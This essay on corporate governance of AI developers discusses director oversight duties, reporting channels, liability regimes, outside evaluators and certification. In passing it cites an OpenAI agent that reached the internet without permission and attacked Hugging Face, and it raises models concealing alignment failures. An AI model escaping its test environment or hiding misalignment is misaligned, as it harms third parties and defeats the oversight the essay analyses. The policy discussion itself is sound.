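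Matera may be too optimistic about how much these secondary warnings would help a shareholder. He cites *Stone v. Ritter* as a case in which liability depended on ignoring signs that a compliance system had failed, but the directors in *Stone* won. The second Boeing ruling, issued five months after his article, makes such claims look even harder to win, because the court found no red flag even in a report that a known problem was not improving.

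### Proposals to repair the channel

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2023 that frontier AI developers need an internal audit function, a team inside the company that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Banks have had such teams for decades. The team would check whether the company's risk management works, for instance by comparing the summary that directors received with the results the testers recorded. It would not test models or decide on releases. Whistleblowers could also take their concerns to it.

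Auditors of this kind would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, who needed a way to check the chief executive's account without dismissing him. One objection is that few people can judge a test for dangerous capabilities, and most of them already work on such tests or for a competitor. Auditors who lack that skill may only confirm that staff completed the required paperwork. The company also pays them, and at a developer whose share price is rising fast they may own a lot of its stock. Schuett accepts that internal audit might not be enough and presents it as an obvious first step. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its compliance with the scaling policy about once a year. But the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right, and the policy does not require the reviewers to report to the board.

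A board risk committee is meant to give a few directors time to read more than a summary. Anthropic and OpenAI both have one in some form. Boeing's safety committee did not prevent the door-plug accident, and OpenAI's did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Such committees may have prevented other accidents that nobody can see, but these failures suggest that a committee's usefulness depends on the information it receives. Giving OpenAI's committee a few researchers of its own, with access to raw test results, would probably help more than extra meetings, and the cost would be trivial for a company that spends billions on training models. Managers might object that the committee would become a second safety team, arguing with the first.

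Sharma focuses on what happens when managers override a safeguard. He wants the company to record who made the decision, and why, before the release, and to report any bypassed safeguard promptly to the responsible board committee. The chief executive, he writes, "should not be able to proceed first and explain later". Anthropic's ordinary procedure comes close to allowing management to proceed first and explain to the directors later, though it requires a written assessment first. Sharma would also have the chief financial officer work out the cost of a 90-day delay before each launch. Directors who already know the company could survive a pause are less likely to give way when somebody tells them it can't.

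None of this helps much if managers can decide that an event is too minor to report. A 24-hour reporting rule like Boeing's might have put OpenAI's alert of 27 June before the committee by the next day, 13 days before the attack began. But the on-call staff thought the test could continue, so they probably would not have called the alert serious. The rule would have to depend on a fact, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, rather than on anyone's opinion of how serious the event was. Directors would then receive some reports of trivial events. They could handle a few dozen a year, but if agents broke out every day, the committee would need staff to sort the reports, and those staff would have to answer to the directors.

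## Would stronger duties to know make AI developers safer?

The argument for a stronger duty to know is that directors would have to arrange for reports about model risk, and would learn things from them that they would not otherwise have known. Directors who knew about a danger would find it hard to defend doing nothing, so they would delay the release, pay for better safeguards or order repairs, and fewer people would get hurt.

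### From a duty to a safer model

The law can make companies produce reports, as Boeing's reforms after its first settlement showed, but it demands much less of the reports' quality. Bubb and Cohen (2026) note in *Splitting Caremark's Atom* that a purely cosmetic monitoring system can fail Delaware's good-faith test, but a minimal one usually passes. If the law only required more reporting, an AI developer's board could comply by receiving longer reports that were no more informative.

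Directors can learn about a danger from reports only if somebody can measure it. Spending on testing generally produces knowledge about dangerous capabilities, but there may be no reliable test for an alignment failure that a model conceals. In that case, a well-briefed director might learn only that the researchers disagree, which is still worth knowing before a vote on a release.

Directors who know about a danger do not always act on it. They must stop any breach of law they discover, but if the danger is lawful, a recorded discussion of it makes inaction easier to defend in court. Inaction may still be harder to defend to employees, journalists or the directors' own families, and pressure from them could matter more than legal pressure.

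### The incentive not to look

A board that sets up a reporting channel may receive warnings that it must not ignore. Without a channel, shareholders have few facts to put in a complaint. Bubb and Cohen conclude that not looking is rational when undetected lawbreaking is profitable. The main exception is a legal risk central to the business, where the lack of a channel can itself suggest bad faith, as it did at Blue Bell. For less central legal risks, the later McDonald's ruling, which dismissed the claims against the directors, protects a good-faith decision about how many resources, "if any", to assign to monitoring.

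Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in *The Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life*, use the term "strategic information asceticism" for choosing not to learn a useful fact, though it is available at a reasonable cost, because other people might obtain it and use it against the person who learned it. In their model, a clean-energy firm can run a pilot project before it bids for a city contract. Its expected payoff, rounded, is 125 without the pilot, 128 with a pilot whose results stay private, and 112 if a public-records law gives the results to a competitor. The firm should run the pilot only if it is at least 77% sure of keeping the results private. A law meant to spread information can therefore stop anyone from producing it.

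For an AI developer, the strength of this incentive depends on what the law punishes. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is dangerous. A test that would settle the question costs $2 million, and making a dangerous model safe costs $100 million. Releasing a dangerous model unrepaired would cost $500 million in damages, but only if the law holds the company liable. A company that tests expects to spend $2 million plus 5% of $100 million, which is $7 million. These are the costs of not testing under the four kinds of liability that Allenbach and Zeckhauser distinguish:

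| What the company is liable for | Expected cost of not testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only dangers it actually knew about | Nothing | Don't test |
| Also dangers it strongly suspected and deliberately avoided confirming (wilful blindness) | Nothing, because 5% is not a strong suspicion | Don't test |
| Dangers that a careful company would have found (negligence) | $25 million | Test |
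| Any harm its model does (strict liability) | $25 million | Test |

Delaware's oversight duty is closest to the top two rows. Wilful blindness covers only flagrant cases of avoidance. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute, a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer and then had a lawyer search for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge because the company believed there was probably a patent and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The doctrine doesn't cover directors who have never thought about biological weapons, since they neither believe there is probably a risk nor take steps to avoid confirming it.

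Negligence law does not always excuse ignorance of a danger. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because they had not fitted their boats with radios that would have warned of it.

The law does even less to stop people from keeping what they know out of writing. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but unless a particular statute requires a report, a researcher can lawfully describe a worrying result by phone and never write it down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks, found that lawyers often steered investigators away from written reports to keep the findings out of later lawsuits, and that this made it harder for victims to learn from the attacks. An AI developer's lawyers would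 have the same motive. Delaware's 2025 limits on inspecting records probably give them more reason to keep bad news out of formal board papers, because shareholders can now see little else.

### Pressure on risk assessments at Anthropic

People may also look for a danger and then play down what they find. Until February 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy implied that the company would pause development if a model crossed certain capability thresholds before the matching safeguards were ready. GovAI explains that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, and that the company cited this incentive when it dropped the commitment.

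Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, published an account the day it changed. He described enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards would be strong enough. The company's leaders thought models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a pause, possibly for years, or a comparable slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he had felt pressure to make them.

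His account is valuable because few insiders admit such things, though he had argued for the change for about a year and the story supports his case. It also contains good evidence for firm commitments. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to work together on filters that stop people from tricking the models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes the filters would otherwise have been weaker. Anthropic also reported on those safeguards to its board and the public. Gathering the information showed staff where the defences were weakest. Later, when somebody proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often objected that they would have to explain it in the next update. Supporters of a duty to know hope for roughly this effect, because a reporting requirement influenced decisions that probably never reached a director.

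The safeguards report carried no automatic penalty for bad news, whereas crossing a threshold could have stopped the company's main business. A legal duty would probably distort assessments less if it punished developers for failing to test or for reporting falsely, rather than for finding a danger. Anthropic's later publications offer some support for this. Mowshowitz, who had expected little from the new risk reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August edition revealed alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. He adds that the company might have left out the worst.

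GovAI thinks that removing the penalty by dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, although its reviewers had doubted that the company would ever pause. They suggest requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a set capability level. The directors would then have to make a decision, but the rule would not fix in advance what it must be.

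### Whose losses count

Even perfect information would leave a conflict between shareholders and everyone else. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe that costs the public $10 trillion, and its developer is worth $1.5 trillion. Shareholders are not personally liable for a company's debts, so they can lose no more than the value of their shares. If the victims took the entire company, the shareholders' part of the harm would be:

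$1.5 trillion ÷ $10 trillion = 15%

The remaining $8.5 trillion would fall on other people. Suppose that a six-month delay would reduce the chance of the catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The delay is worth 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, to the public, but only 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion, to the shareholders. If it costs the company $40 billion in lost profit, a board that knows all these figures and serves only its shareholders will release the model on time. It would do the same whenever the delay cost more than $15 billion, even if the cost was well below the $100 billion the delay is worth to the public.

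The 15% estimate is generous. It assumes that the victims could prove what caused the catastrophe, that a court would hold the developer liable for all of it, and that the company is very valuable. For a developer worth $50 billion, the shareholders' part would be 0.5%.

Many shareholders also own shares in hundreds of other companies, which a $10 trillion disaster would damage too. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued the company's directors, arguing that they should consider how Meta's conduct affected investors with diversified portfolios. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected his argument in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), holding that directors must pursue the value of their own company and need not protect their shareholders' other investments. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the whole $10 trillion loss, but shareholders can do little if the directors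 ignore it.

Better oversight could even make AI developers less safe in some circumstances. Stanford GSB's *When “Good” Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior* describes a model by Anat Admati and co-authors in which companies can profit from harming people. In the model, a focus on shareholder value can be harmful when law enforcement is weak. By the same reasoning, a better-informed board would avoid accidents that hurt its company, but might also get better at choosing risks that harm others and profit the company. This may be uncommon at AI developers, where a serious accident could also ruin the company.

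### Evidence from lawsuits, mines and data breaches

Direct evidence about *Marchand*'s effects is scarce, partly because nobody can count the disasters that better oversight prevented. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) analyses every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began and concludes that the duty has reshaped boardroom practice but that courts rarely impose liability. Its data come from court decisions, so they are much better evidence of how judges rule than of whether products became safer.

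Research on shareholder lawsuits in general suggests that they influence boards, though not necessarily towards safety. In 2003 Delaware courts began letting more derivative suits survive early dismissal. A comparison of 2,153 listed companies between 1999 and 2007 found that Delaware companies afterwards tied their chief executives' pay and jobs more closely to performance than companies elsewhere did. Such findings can be fragile. In 2019 Ian Appel linked state laws that hinder derivative suits to companies adopting more protections for their managers, but a 2023 re-examination traced the result to a few companies and found that most of the changes had been announced before the laws passed.

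The most encouraging evidence comes from mining. Since 2010, US law has required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their SEC filings, even though a government agency already published the same records. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines that the rule did not cover. The rule reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%, and lowered labour productivity by about 0.9%. Since the records were already public, the improvement presumably came from a change in who paid attention to them. But mines have enough injuries for executives and investors to follow a trend, whereas an AI developer could go for years without a catastrophe while its models became steadily more dangerous.

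Duties to report breaches seem to have a smaller effect. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), estimated that state laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6%. Filings under the SEC's cyber rules show which form companies choose, but not whether hackers succeed less often. An increase in reports could mean more attacks or more honest reporting, and a jump in reported AI incidents after a new law would be just as hard to interpret.

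### Directors' insurance

Insurance weakens the threat of personal liability. As Bubb and Cohen explain, Delaware lets a company insure its directors even against liabilities it could not lawfully reimburse. Insurers, not directors, paid the $237.5 million in the first Boeing settlement. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a court has made a final finding of it, so directors accused of bad faith have a strong reason to settle before judgment. This may partly explain why, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025), no shareholder had ever won a claim of a total lack of oversight when Meta's directors settled.

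Bubb and Cohen reply that insurance preserves the claim, and that insurers can still influence companies through the premiums they charge. That influence seems limited. When the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry in the 2000s, they found that insurers tried to set premiums according to the quality of a company's governance but did very little to monitor or improve it. At a developer worth $1.5 trillion, a higher premium would hardly affect a decision about a $40 billion delay. The insurance also wouldn't cover much of a catastrophe, as Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus.

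### Should Delaware expand the duty?

Shiman calls the supposed revolution in oversight "more rhetoric than reality", and returned to the theme in a September 2026 post, *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*. If he is right, directors fear the duty more than its record in court justifies. That fear might lead companies to spend money on unnecessary compliance work, or it might make boards careful at little expense. Either way, the effect could fade as directors' lawyers take account of findings like his.

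Robert Rhee, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2026, divides corporate bad faith into four distinct forms: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of law, failure of oversight, and waste. His classification suggests a limit on what a wider duty to know would add, though it is not itself an argument against one. If directors knowingly let a developer skip a test that the law requires, shareholders can already sue them for a knowing violation.

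Arlen, the leading defender of stronger duties, argues that fining companies deters too little because the authorities detect and punish corporate crime so seldom that many companies can profit from it. Managers may also break the law for their own reasons when the company gains nothing. Directors therefore need a personal incentive to intervene. In *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark* (2023), she proposes enhanced duties to acquire information, designed to protect society as well as shareholders. According to Bubb and Cohen, these duties would apply to laws that are mission-critical to the company or that guard against serious physical injury. California's SB 53 would presumably qualify on the second ground, so shareholders would not have to show that a $1 million fine threatened the business.

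Bubb and Cohen would replace the oversight duty with two duties. A duty to protect shareholders would require reasonable systems for monitoring business performance and operational risks, even where no law was at stake. It would cover failures like the board inattention that preceded the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which they say the present duty does not cover. A duty to protect the public would require systems aimed at obeying laws that prohibit conduct, such as a ban on drunk driving, but not laws that only set a price for it, such as parking meter charges. Directors would breach either duty if their monitoring was grossly negligent, but a charter clause could excuse them from damages only under the duty to shareholders.

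They would also change how courts calculate damages for neglecting the public duty. Suppose a developer earns $3 billion from an unlawful release and pays $1 billion in penalties and settlements. If a court subtracts the gains from the losses, the company has no net loss, so its directors owe nothing. Bubb and Cohen would have the court ignore the gains and hold the directors liable for the $1 billion.

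For model risk, this proposal is most useful where a legislature has already passed a relevant law. Directors could no longer justify neglecting SB 53 by calling it peripheral to the business. A dangerous but lawful model would fall under the duty to shareholders, for which the charter clause would usually eliminate damages. Informed directors could also still decide to release the model.

Companies might respond to stronger duties by leaving Delaware. Bubb and Cohen mention eXp World Holdings, which listed pending derivative litigation among its reasons for considering a move to Texas. They think Delaware can still be somewhat strict, because Congress tends to take over when a scandal makes state law look too lenient.

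### Strict liability and licensing

Strict liability removes the incentive to stay ignorant, since the company pays regardless of what it knew. It doesn't solve the 15% problem, because a bankrupt developer cannot pay the other $8.5 trillion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. Developers would then pay in instalments, before any catastrophe, for damages they could never afford afterwards. This depends on small accidents happening first and on courts being able to estimate how bad they might have been.

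Under a licensing system, a developer would need approval before releasing a model, as the proposed MONITOR Act would require. It would gain nothing by avoiding tests, because it couldn't get approval without the results. A regulator can also take full account of harm to the public. But somebody in government has to understand the evidence. The US aviation regulator certified the 737 MAX after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and a regulator with too few AI specialists would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way. Licensing would also delay harmless models.

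### Evaluators whom the developer does not choose

Mandatory outside evaluation could give directors findings that managers have not filtered. Its value depends heavily on who selects and pays the evaluator, as an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat showed (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*). Under the existing system, each plant hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

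In an AI version, developers might pay into a common fund and a public body might assign the evaluators. Anthropic has argued that broad outside review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI answers that a commitment to use such organisations would encourage people to build them. A legal requirement would create demand more reliably than a promise, though competent evaluators would probably be scarce at first.

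### Certification on the Sarbanes-Oxley pattern

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer, rather than its directors, to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood. They must also state that they have set up controls designed to bring material information to them, and have evaluated whether those controls work. The second statement comes close to a duty to know, because an executive who had arranged to hear nothing could not truthfully make it. Knowingly certifying a false report can carry up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully up to 20.

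A similar law for AI developers could require the chief executive and the chair of the board's safety committee to certify that:

- the company ran every test its safety framework requires;
- the testers' own results, and any objections from staff, reached the committee;
- the signatories know of nothing that contradicts the company's public statements about safety.

Sarbanes-Oxley gives some grounds for optimism. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved, though the evidence that the act caused this was weak. Compliance was expensive, especially for smaller companies, but became cheaper over time.

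The criminal penalties are severe but have been hard to use. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. A chief executive who certified a dangerous model could likewise blame the research staff.

Accountants have agreed rules about what a certified figure means, but there are no equivalent rules for model evaluations, so an executive could honestly certify that a model had passed a weak test. Certification would be most useful when it covered facts that an outsider could check, such as whether the testers allowed one attempt or 20, and whether the test environment was cut off from the internet.
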